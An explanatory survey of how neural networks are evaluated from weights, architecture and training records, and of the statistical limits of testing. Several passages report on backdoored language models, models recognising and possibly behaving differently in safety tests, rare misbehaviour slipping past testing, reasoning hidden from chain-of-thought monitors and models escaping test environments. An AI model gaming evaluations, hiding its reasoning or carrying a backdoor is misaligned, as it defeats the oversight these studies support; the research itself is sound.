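# Evaluating neural networks without running them

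## What counts as evaluating a network without running it?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers. A training procedure starts with random values for these numbers and adjusts them, example by example, until the outputs are good enough by some measure. People usually evaluate the trained network by running it on test inputs. For example, they might count an image classifier's mistakes on ten thousand new photographs, or grade a language model's answers to questions.

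Such tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried, but people can also study the file that holds the network's numbers. Researchers have proved statements about infinitely many inputs at once, calculated average outputs without sampling, and searched the numbers for signs of tampering. Some want a guarantee that no finite test can provide, and others worry about failures that appear only on a rare trigger. More recently, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites language models' escapes from testing environments as the reason for wanting audits that never start the model.

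### The parts of a network

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes a network as a graph of nodes joined by arrows. Input nodes receive the raw data, such as the brightness of each pixel. Every other node takes the numbers on its incoming arrows, does a small calculation and passes on one number. The nodes usually form an input layer, some hidden layers and an output layer. In the multilayer perceptron, a basic design, each node receives the outputs of the whole layer before it. The arrangement of layers and arrows is called the *architecture*.

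A hidden node, or unit, multiplies each incoming number by a *weight*, adds up the results (often with a constant, which counts as a weight here) and applies an activation function. A very common one is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others unchanged, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. The bend at 0 lets networks approximate any continuous function, because without it any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

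A *forward pass* is one run of the network on one input. A unit's *activation* is the value it takes during that pass. Activations vary with the input, while the weights of a trained network are fixed. Training also leaves a *training record*: the data, the settings, the loss curve (how the error fell over time) and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training).

### A network small enough to run by hand

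Picture two dots on the left for the inputs x1 and x2, two dots in the middle for the hidden units, and one dot on the right for the output y. Four arrows run from left to middle and two from middle to right. Every arrow carries the weight 1, except the arrow from x2 to the lower hidden unit, which carries −1. That makes six weights, and the network computes

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

Running the network on x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.25 gives the upper unit 0.75 and the lower unit 0.25. ReLU changes neither, and the output is 1.

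How large can y get? The run shows that the maximum is at least 1, and that is all it shows. A network that always outputs 1 would have produced the same result. So would 1 + 1000·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.75), which gives 1 on this input and 1,251 when both inputs are 1. Someone who had only the run could not tell the three networks apart, though their maxima and their averages are nothing alike. (Both questions are also incomplete as they stand. If x1 may grow without limit then so does y, so a maximum needs a stated set of inputs, and an average needs a probability distribution over them. Once somebody supplies these, the six weights settle both answers.)

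More runs help, but how much they help depends on how the inputs were chosen. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center, a research group that works on replacing sampling with calculation, imagines a function of n bits that returns 1 on each of a hundred checked inputs. An estimate based on sampling puts the function's average at 1. Suppose another estimator may use only structural reasons, and its one rough argument points to an average of 0. It should answer 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 for 20 bits, because it counts the hundred checked inputs as 1 and the rest as 0. The answers differ because the sampling estimate relies on the assumption that unseen inputs resemble seen ones. That assumption is justified, with high probability, if the inputs were drawn at random, but not if they were picked by hand.

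### The obstacle is computation

*Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) points out that a network's weights and architecture fully specify what it does on every possible input. For a language model, they specify the probabilities of the next piece of text, while the text actually produced also depends on random sampling and the surrounding software. Someone who has the weights and architecture therefore has all the information that determines what the network does, but lacks a feasible way to work it out.

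A standard image of a handwritten digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros, which is far too many to run through a network. Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network obeys a given rule on a given set of inputs is also NP-hard, so no known method avoids an explosive growth in computation in the worst cases.

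A network's weights determine its function, but quite different sets of weights can compute the same function. Swapping the two hidden units of the small network, along with their arrows, changes the file but not the behaviour. The units in a layer of ten can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the behaviour. Atkinson notes that every project that tries to learn from raw weights has to deal with this somehow.

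### Four kinds of evidence

*Static inspection* means examining a network's weights, architecture or training record without running a forward pass. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network as plain numbers. Astra had no tools, and it correctly identified the game as Breakout. Static inspection can involve a lot of calculation, such as multiplying weight matrices together or computing statistics over them, as long as no input goes through the network.

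Evaluating a network without running it can also draw on runs that somebody else made. A loss curve is a log of forward passes during training, and some architectures store running averages of past activations next to the weights. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 could correctly infer from such averages that training had stopped after about three steps. The sensible test seems to be whether the evaluator runs the network themselves.

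*Propagation* uses a network's weights to calculate what the network does to a whole set or distribution of inputs. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by 3 and then applies ReLU. Albarghouthi handles every number from 2 to 3 at once by tracking only the two endpoints. Multiplying by 3 turns [2, 3] into [6, 9], which ReLU leaves unchanged. In bigger networks, the intervals tend to be too wide and include values the network never produces.

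Distributions can be propagated in a similar way. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from a bell curve over inputs and carry a summary of it (means, covariances, sometimes finer terms) through each layer of an untrained network with random weights to estimate its average output. Propagation is worth distinguishing from running the network because its conclusion covers inputs that nobody picked out, even though the multiplications are much the same and an interval containing a single point just reproduces the ordinary forward pass.

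Another category is *running the model while reading its activations*. Much white-box evaluation belongs here, despite its misleading name. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as full access to a system, including its weights, activations and gradients (how the output would shift if an input or weight moved slightly), plus the ability to train it further. The techniques it lists include gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning. A gradient-based attack runs the network, works out which change to the input would push the output towards failure, then runs the network again with that change. Fine-tuning requires a great many forward passes. According to Ahmed, mainstream interpretability research, which tries to explain a network's internal computations, needs activations from forward passes, access to internal states,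 or both.

So the term "white-box" describes what an auditor may access, but doesn't specify whether the model was run. Sources also disagree about what it covers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the training procedure and source code in white-box access, while Casper and colleagues put methodology and code in a separate category, "outside-the-box". The label "weight space" doesn't rule out running the model either. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) covers a field that treats weights as data, but some methods in that field run a model on specially learned probe inputs and characterise it by its responses, as *The Reference Matters* (2026) describes.

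Activations exist only for the inputs somebody chose to run, so a method that relies on them can miss some of the same behaviour that ordinary testing misses. Atkinson worries about behaviour that depends on a very unusual combination of features. If none of the chosen inputs has that combination, the activations may give no hint of the behaviour.

*Behavioural tests* judge only a network's outputs, so they need only black-box access (the ability to send queries and see the results). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors should have at least this access, because the results are faithful to how the actual system behaves. This is an advantage over the methods above, where a mistaken theory of the internals can lead to a wrong conclusion. Casper and colleagues object that the choice of queries biases the result, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust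 the outputs on just those cases without fixing the fault.

### Different questions to ask of a network

The strictest question is whether a property holds for *every input in a set*. Albarghouthi writes such properties in the form "for any input x that meets this condition, the output meets that one". A typical example is that the label is still "dog" for every image that differs from a given photograph of a dog by at most 0.1 in the brightness of each pixel. Testing can refute such a property with one counterexample, but can prove it only by covering every input in the set.

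An *average* is easier to estimate, since a few odd inputs barely change it. The *chance of a rare failure* is formally also an average, the mean of a score that is 1 for each input on which the network fails and 0 for every other input. But it requires a much more accurate estimate. An estimate with an error of one part in a thousand is good enough for most averages but useless for a failure that occurs once in a million inputs, and ten thousand random runs would most likely contain no such failure.

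Someone may instead suspect *something hidden*, such as a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. To build a test case, Goworek and colleagues trained pairs of small language models with 190 million weights each, and poisoned one model in each pair so that a certain keyword would make it produce gibberish. One working trigger is enough to show that a backdoor is present, but saying that there is none is again a claim about every input. It is harder to check than the claim about the dog photograph, because nobody has written down what the forbidden behaviour would look like.

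The last question is *where a model came from*: what data it was trained on, which model it was derived from, and in what order its versions were made. Behaviour may not reveal this even in principle, because two networks that compute the same function will pass and fail the same tests whatever their histories. The weights and the training record are the natural place to look, but the evidence there can still be thin. When Goworek and colleagues made the poisoned model by training the clean one a little further, Astra described the two files as "related checkpoints" but could rarely tell which came later.

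### What kind of answer comes back

A *proof* settles a question within its assumptions, but a failed attempt may leave the question open. Suppose an output must stay below 10. If propagation returns the interval [6, 9], the output is proven to stay below the limit. If it returns [6, 12], the network may break the limit, or the interval may be wider than the network's actual range of outputs. Running a network can also produce a proof if the tests cover every possible input, which is feasible for a network with ten on-off inputs because they have only 1,024 combinations.

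An *estimate with known error* is a number with a margin of error. The standard example is Monte Carlo sampling, which averages the network's outputs on random inputs. Quadrupling the number of runs halves its typical error. Some margins hold only on average. For example, the theorems of Wu and colleagues bound the squared error averaged over random choices of the weights, so the error for a particular network could be larger.

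A *correlation* holds across a population of models and may fail for the one being evaluated. Atkinson trained 60,000 image classifiers, each to pick out one of 1,000 kinds of object, and then trained another network to predict the object from the weights alone. Its top prediction was right 71.3% of the time. Atkinson then shuffled the units in some classifiers without moving the weights that belonged to those units, which breaks the classifiers' behaviour. The predictions got worse but stayed far better than chance. So the second network had partly learned patterns in how such files tend to look that had little to do with what the classifiers do.

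A *clue*, which is weaker still, is a reason to look harder in a particular place. Astra picked out the model poisoned throughout its training in 10 of 10 attempts. The instructions said that one of the two models was poisoned, so guessing would get all 10 right about once in a thousand tries. Yet Astra never found the keyword. It mistook some rare tokens (units of text) for the trigger because their numbers had changed in one model and hardly at all in the other, but those changes were probably a by-product of the gibberish. Ahmed reports that Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the public image collection CIFAR-10 as the training data of several networks. It also gave CIFAR-10 as its best guess, at 45% confidence, for a version with scrambled weights that could no longer classify anything. The number of inputs and outputs is enough to suggest that answer, so a correct guess does not show an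 understanding of the weights.

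## What can tests establish, and where do they stop?

A behavioural test runs the system that people will use, including the parts that aren't in the weights. For instance, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with filters that hand some conversations to an older model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that these handovers made behaviour slightly worse on several measures, because the older models were less well behaved, and nobody could have learned this from Fable 5.1's weights alone.

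Testing a network requires no theory of its internals. If the test inputs are a random sample, ordinary probability theory gives the margin of error.

### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose a network fails on 1% of inputs, and a tester tries 100 inputs at random. Each input passes with probability 0.99, so all 100 pass with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 300 inputs, that probability drops to about 5%. A network with a failure rate of 1% or more therefore has at most about a 5% chance of passing all 300 tests. If a network does pass them all, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%.

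For N tests, the limit is the rate p at which a clean run has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives N · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/N. This rule works well once N is above 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with no complications so far.

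| Tests, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate, with a billion uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A billion uses a day is realistic. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models process billions of queries daily, while evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands.

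The limit describes how high the network's failure rate could be, so even a perfect network would get the same 3/N. A single failure among the N tests raises the limit to about 4.7/N.

### The argument from aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

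They then asked how long software must run without failing before anyone should believe that it is this reliable. Assume that failures arrive at a constant rate, and that the observer starts out with no idea what the rate is. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run without failure for any length of time has an even chance of running without failure for that long again. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

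An observer who already has good reasons to trust the software can start from a more favourable belief, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that belief. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, more or less has to believe in the million hours beforehand. A developer's track record can't justify so strong a belief. If ten earlier products all met the target, and nothing else is known, the chance that the eleventh will meet it is 11/12.

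Repairing faults as they turn up brings diminishing returns, because the common faults turn up first. In one command and control system, a nearly twelvefold increase in total testing time lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on each ten-hour flight would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. Running ten thousand copies at once would still take 114 years.

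But they also found that a system receiving one input a day in service, and able to process a test input in a tenth of a second, would need only about 1.3 years of testing. This doesn't help with flight control, which handles ten or more inputs every second. It might help with a network that reads a few hundred medical scans a day, if somebody could supply millions of scans with known answers.

Cheaper computing has since made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that the limit then comes from other doubts, such as whether the testing equipment and whatever judges the outputs can be trusted. They also complained that people kept crediting them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, when they had argued that the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. According to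 *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 takes a similar position, highly recommending statistical testing for the most critical software while acknowledging how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way.

### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

The 3/N rule uses only whether each test passed or failed. But because a language model's text is partly random, the same query might get a refusal 999 times and a forbidden answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Two queries that both pass may have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a trillion. They measure these probabilities on a small set of queries and use the differences to try to predict the highest one in a much larger set.

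Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that as n grows, the logarithm of Q(n) tends to shrink towards zero as a power of n. If Q(100) is 10⁻⁸ and Q(1,000) is 10⁻⁶, for example, the exponent has shrunk in size by a quarter, from −8 to −6, and it should shrink by a quarter again with every further factor of ten. Q(10,000) should be about 10⁻⁴·⁵, and Q(100,000) about 10⁻³·⁴, or one in 2,400. To make the forecast, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), which turns the pattern into a straight line when plotted against log n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line but doesn't guarantee one.

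They tried this on Claude models, with queries that sought instructions for making dangerous substances. Forecasts for 90,000 queries from a sample of 900 came within a factor of ten of the true worst case 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been a long way out. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. (Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error here.)

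Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single forward pass per query. Measuring whether the model gives useful instructions in any wording requires repeated sampling. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million outputs in total. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed by using importance sampling. This method samples from a copy of the model steered towards the harmful behaviour, where examples are common, and then corrects for the steering.

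The largest deployment that Jones and colleagues could check was about a thousand times the size of the test set, and going from thousands of queries to billions is a much larger extrapolation. They also assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. The extrapolation relies on the worst queries being extreme versions of the bad ones in the sample, and a backdoor could make that false. If a trigger appears in one query in ten million, the ten highest scores in a sample of a thousand probably show no sign of it.

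### Test inputs and real inputs

Both the 3/N rule and the extrapolation need test inputs drawn independently from the distribution the system will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be very reliable at one site and much less so at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure for one environment into one for another. Some users of language models also try to make them fail, and Jones and colleagues point out that these users may change their queries in response to what the model does.

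Safety tests of language models often aren't designed to imitate normal use. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic used another model to probe the one under study in about 4,100 simulated sessions, based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. The scenarios overrepresent situations that the company considers revealing or dangerous, and underrepresent very long tasks and languages other than English. Dividing 3 by 4,100 would therefore give a limit of 0.07% that doesn't apply to the failure rate in normal use, and Anthropic treats the scores mainly as a way of comparing models. Giving up an estimate of the failure rate seems reasonable, because hand-picked tests probably find more failures per test than random ones.

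It also matters whether the tests are independent, because a thousand rewordings of one scenario may amount to little more than one test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns more generally that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

### Noticing the failures

If a judge catches only half of all failures, at random, the limit doubles to 6/N, but more tests can bring it back down. More tests won't help if the judge misses a whole category of failure. Jones and colleagues encountered a version of this problem, because a check for one specific harmful sentence passes an answer that gives the same instructions in a different word order.

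Judging an image classifier's outputs is usually easy because somebody has labelled the test images in advance. Open-ended outputs can take longer to judge than to produce. Anthropic's audit used Claude Mythos 5 both to conduct the sessions and to score them on several dozen dimensions. This makes thousands of sessions practical, but the result then depends on the judgement of another neural network, which also needs to be evaluated.

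### Models that recognise a test

The statistics also assume that the system behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested, but language models can sometimes tell when they are, an ability known as *evaluation awareness*. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 opportunities for blackmail and other crimes. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model often said that it seemed to be in a test. The set consisted of many variants of only three scenarios, so Anthropic assumed that the model recognised the other variants as tests too, and did not trust the results to represent real situations.

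Counting such remarks is the usual way to measure evaluation awareness, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When the institute asked Claude models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 detected 12.5% of the evaluations and its successor, Opus 4.6, detected 45.5%. Yet the share of cases in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3% between the two versions, so a count of remarks alone would have suggested that evaluation awareness was declining.

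To study silent recognition, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open language model, to put the sign § in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, without discussing this in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. It also appeared in 14.8% of answers to real users' messages. So the model seems to react mostly to whether a prompt looks like an exam question, and it gives many false alarms. Methods that read the model's activations could not reliably predict when the sign would appear.

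*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open models and found that all of them represent evaluation and deployment differently in at least some layers. This could partly be because people write test prompts differently from real ones.

How much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model voiced awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models did, but that this awareness had only modest effects on behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite some experiments in which strengthening or weakening the awareness shifted safety-relevant behaviour, in directions that varied by model, and another in which the effect was small at most. Models can also fail tests they seem to recognise. The Fable 5.1 card describes cases in which the model's activations suggested that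 it thought the situation was a fake one meant to test whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway.

How much this weakens a test result depends on which tests the model recognises. If it recognised a random half and behaved perfectly on those, the other half would still be good evidence, and the limit would be 6/N. But the tests that matter most for safety tend to involve extreme situations that are hard to stage convincingly. If the model recognised all of these tests, they would give almost no information about how it behaves in real situations of that kind.

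A model could also pass a test without recognising it, by misbehaving so rarely that a test of ordinary size would probably miss it. Anthropic tested this ability by telling its models to take a harmless action 1% of the time. They took it at all only when the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a procedure for producing one. Without that help, Fable 5.1 never took the action in 4,000 samples per setting, where a true 1% rate would have produced about 40 instances. This is reassuring about the ability, but 4,000 clean samples are still compatible with a rate of 0.075%, or 750,000 instances a day at a billion daily uses.

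## What do the architecture and the training record settle?

Some properties of a network follow from its architecture, whatever weights training produces. An architecture can therefore sometimes rule out a failure that occurs once in a billion uses, which a test of ordinary size can't do.

### Guarantees by construction

Let f be any network with two inputs. Suppose an engineer builds a larger network that runs f twice and adds the results:

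g(x1, x2) = f(x1, x2) + f(x2, x1)

Swapping the inputs to g only swaps its two terms, so g gives the same answer in either order, before and after training and on inputs nobody has tried. *Deep Sets* (Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to get the same kind of guarantee for collections of objects, by applying one small network to each object and adding up the results. Convolutional image networks apply the same weights at every position, so shifting the picture shifts the activations, apart from effects at the edges and where the network skips positions.

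A bank might want a credit score that never falls when an applicant's income rises. If every weight between income and score is zero or positive, and the activation functions never decrease, then a higher income can only raise each value computed from it or leave it unchanged. An engineer can keep the weights from going negative by letting training choose any number w and using w² as the weight. But with ReLU alone, the score can only curve upwards, so a later pay rise can never add less to the score than an earlier one of the same size. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, remove this restriction by giving some units a flipped activation function that bends the other way.

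Engineers can also limit how fast a network's outputs change. A network has *Lipschitz constant* L if moving the input by a distance r never moves the output by more than L·r. The network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, and ReLU's is 1. Dividing each weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector therefore keeps the whole network's constant at or below 1. Suppose such a classifier scores "dog" 5 points above every other label for a photograph. A change of size r moves each score by at most r and narrows the lead by at most 2r, so no change smaller than 2.5 can alter the label. The bound on the constant follows from the construction, but measuring the 5-point lead requires running the network on the photograph.

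Transformers, which most language models use, don't automatically have this limit. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the standard form of attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens, has no finite Lipschitz constant when inputs may be arbitrarily large. A more basic difficulty is that someone has to be able to state a property before building it in, and nobody has found an arrangement of layers that guarantees truthful answers.

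### What one forward pass cannot compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so the number of sequential steps in a single forward pass doesn't depend on the input's length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a circuit of fixed depth can reproduce the forward pass if the precision of the internal numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. Each gate in the circuit checks whether enough of its inputs are on, and the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input length.

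Complexity theorists widely believe that such circuits cannot work out where each of five cups ends up after an arbitrarily long list of shuffles. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer of this kind can solve the puzzle in one pass for lists of every length, however it is trained. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a related limit without relying on an unproven assumption. To follow a chain of L look-ups, each using the answer to the one before, a transformer with L layers has to get much wider as the input grows.

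A model can overcome these limits by writing out its reasoning. It can write down the cups' positions after each shuffle and read them back in the next forward pass, so each pass handles only one shuffle. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that transformers with polynomially many written steps can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

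These theorems are little help in predicting when a particular model will fail. Combining a million shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes about 20 rounds. A transformer with enough layers for 20 rounds could in principle do this in one pass, although training might never produce the weights for it.

These limits may still be useful to people who monitor AI systems. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that on sufficiently hard tasks a model has to write out its reasoning, which a monitor can then read. This depends on the architecture, because a model that carried hidden numbers as well as words from one pass to the next could do long reasoning that nobody can read. The plan of the layers is enough to show whether a model can do this.

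### How much the weights can store

The size of a network's file limits how much the network can memorise, since a 16-bit weight can hold at most 16 bits of information. For *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small transformers on random sequences to measure how much of this capacity training can use. Random sequences have no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them.

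Morris and colleagues measured how much models memorize by training them on random tokens. A token chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities takes 11 bits to write down. If the trained model gives every correct token a probability of one half, a compression program that uses the model needs only 1 bit per token, so the other 10 must be in the weights. As they added more data, the total stored in the weights levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

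At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues cite a model of this size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly two thousand times as much. Even allowing for compression, the model can't have memorised more than a small part of that text, which we can work out without running it. But the calculation can't rule out that the model memorised a particular document, since a 100-bit password would take up the capacity of only about 28 weights.

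The 3.6 figure also depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per weight for made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 for random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 on one model for adapters, which are small sets of weights added to an existing model. It treats its estimates as lower bounds. Each of these figures is what a particular training procedure achieved, and a better procedure might store more.

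### Predicting the loss

The most familiar part of a training record is the loss curve. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate the loss for a language model. The evaluator looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. This average is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. A probability of 0.4, for example, gives a value of about 0.92 before averaging.

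Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as the model, the data and the computing power grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted the formula

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the unpredictability that even a perfect model would face, and the other terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite data. For Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives 1.99. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives 1.94. The two took a similar amount of computing to train, and the smaller one did perform better.

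A forecast like this needs two numbers from the training plan and no weights. The constants are less certain than they look, however. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the data and estimated one constant at 1.82 instead of 1.69. In at least one published case, the method has also worked in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

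### The acceleration of 2026

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI released losses for its models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that all developers should adopt this measure and use it to inform shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

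Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. All 13 models were tested on the same set of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the old rate, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years.

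If computing power grows by the same factor every year, a scaling law alone implies that the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the yearly drops get smaller. The steeper curve therefore means that something else changed, such as the training methods, the data or how fast computing power grew.

One possible explanation, proposed in *gw's Shortform* (2026), is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. The curve fits this explanation, since the loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). That post also mentions a suspicion that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, but expresses doubt about it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till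 glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from four to ten times depending on the fit, and that Anthropic's losses also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

None of this refutes the scaling laws, because a law fitted to one way of training doesn't predict the results of another. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against computing power, which would test the laws much better than plotting them against dates. An evaluator who extends last year's trend can be badly wrong, even about loss, the quantity that researchers predict best.

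### From loss to conduct

Even a perfect forecast of the loss would leave most questions about a model's behaviour open. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. In that second stage, developers reward the model for things like solving science problems and being honest. Anthropic's comparison of OpenAI models, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces it, shows how much the second stage can matter:

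| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores below both o1 and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. The pattern extends beyond OpenAI. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that, among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed loss rose about half as fast as capability at the frontier.

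Loss is also an average, so rare events barely change it. If a poisoned model goes badly wrong on one text in a million, and its loss on those texts is higher by 10, its overall loss rises by 0.00001. That is 1/200 of the tiny difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3.

A high loss doesn't prove that a model is weak. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite. They expect subtler tricks to be possible, and suggest that auditors read the training code and data and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

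### Bounds on the gap between training and new data

A *generalisation bound* limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. Take a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of tokens the network guesses wrong. If somebody had picked the network before seeing n independent examples, the chance that its true loss exceeds its loss on those examples by more than ε would be at most exp(−2nε²).

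Training, however, picks the network to suit the examples. Suppose the finished network compresses to C bits, by a method fixed in advance. Then it is one of at most 2ᶜ possible networks, and a bound that covers all of them is safe whichever one training picks. This multiplies the chance of error by 2ᶜ. Setting the product equal to an allowed chance d and solving for ε gives

gap ≤ √((C ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2n)

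With C = 10⁹ bits and n = 10¹² examples, C ln 2 is about 690 million and ln(1/d) is only about 3 for a 5% chance of error, so the gap is at most 0.019. A network that guessed 40% of its training tokens wrong would therefore guess at most 41.9% of new ones wrong.

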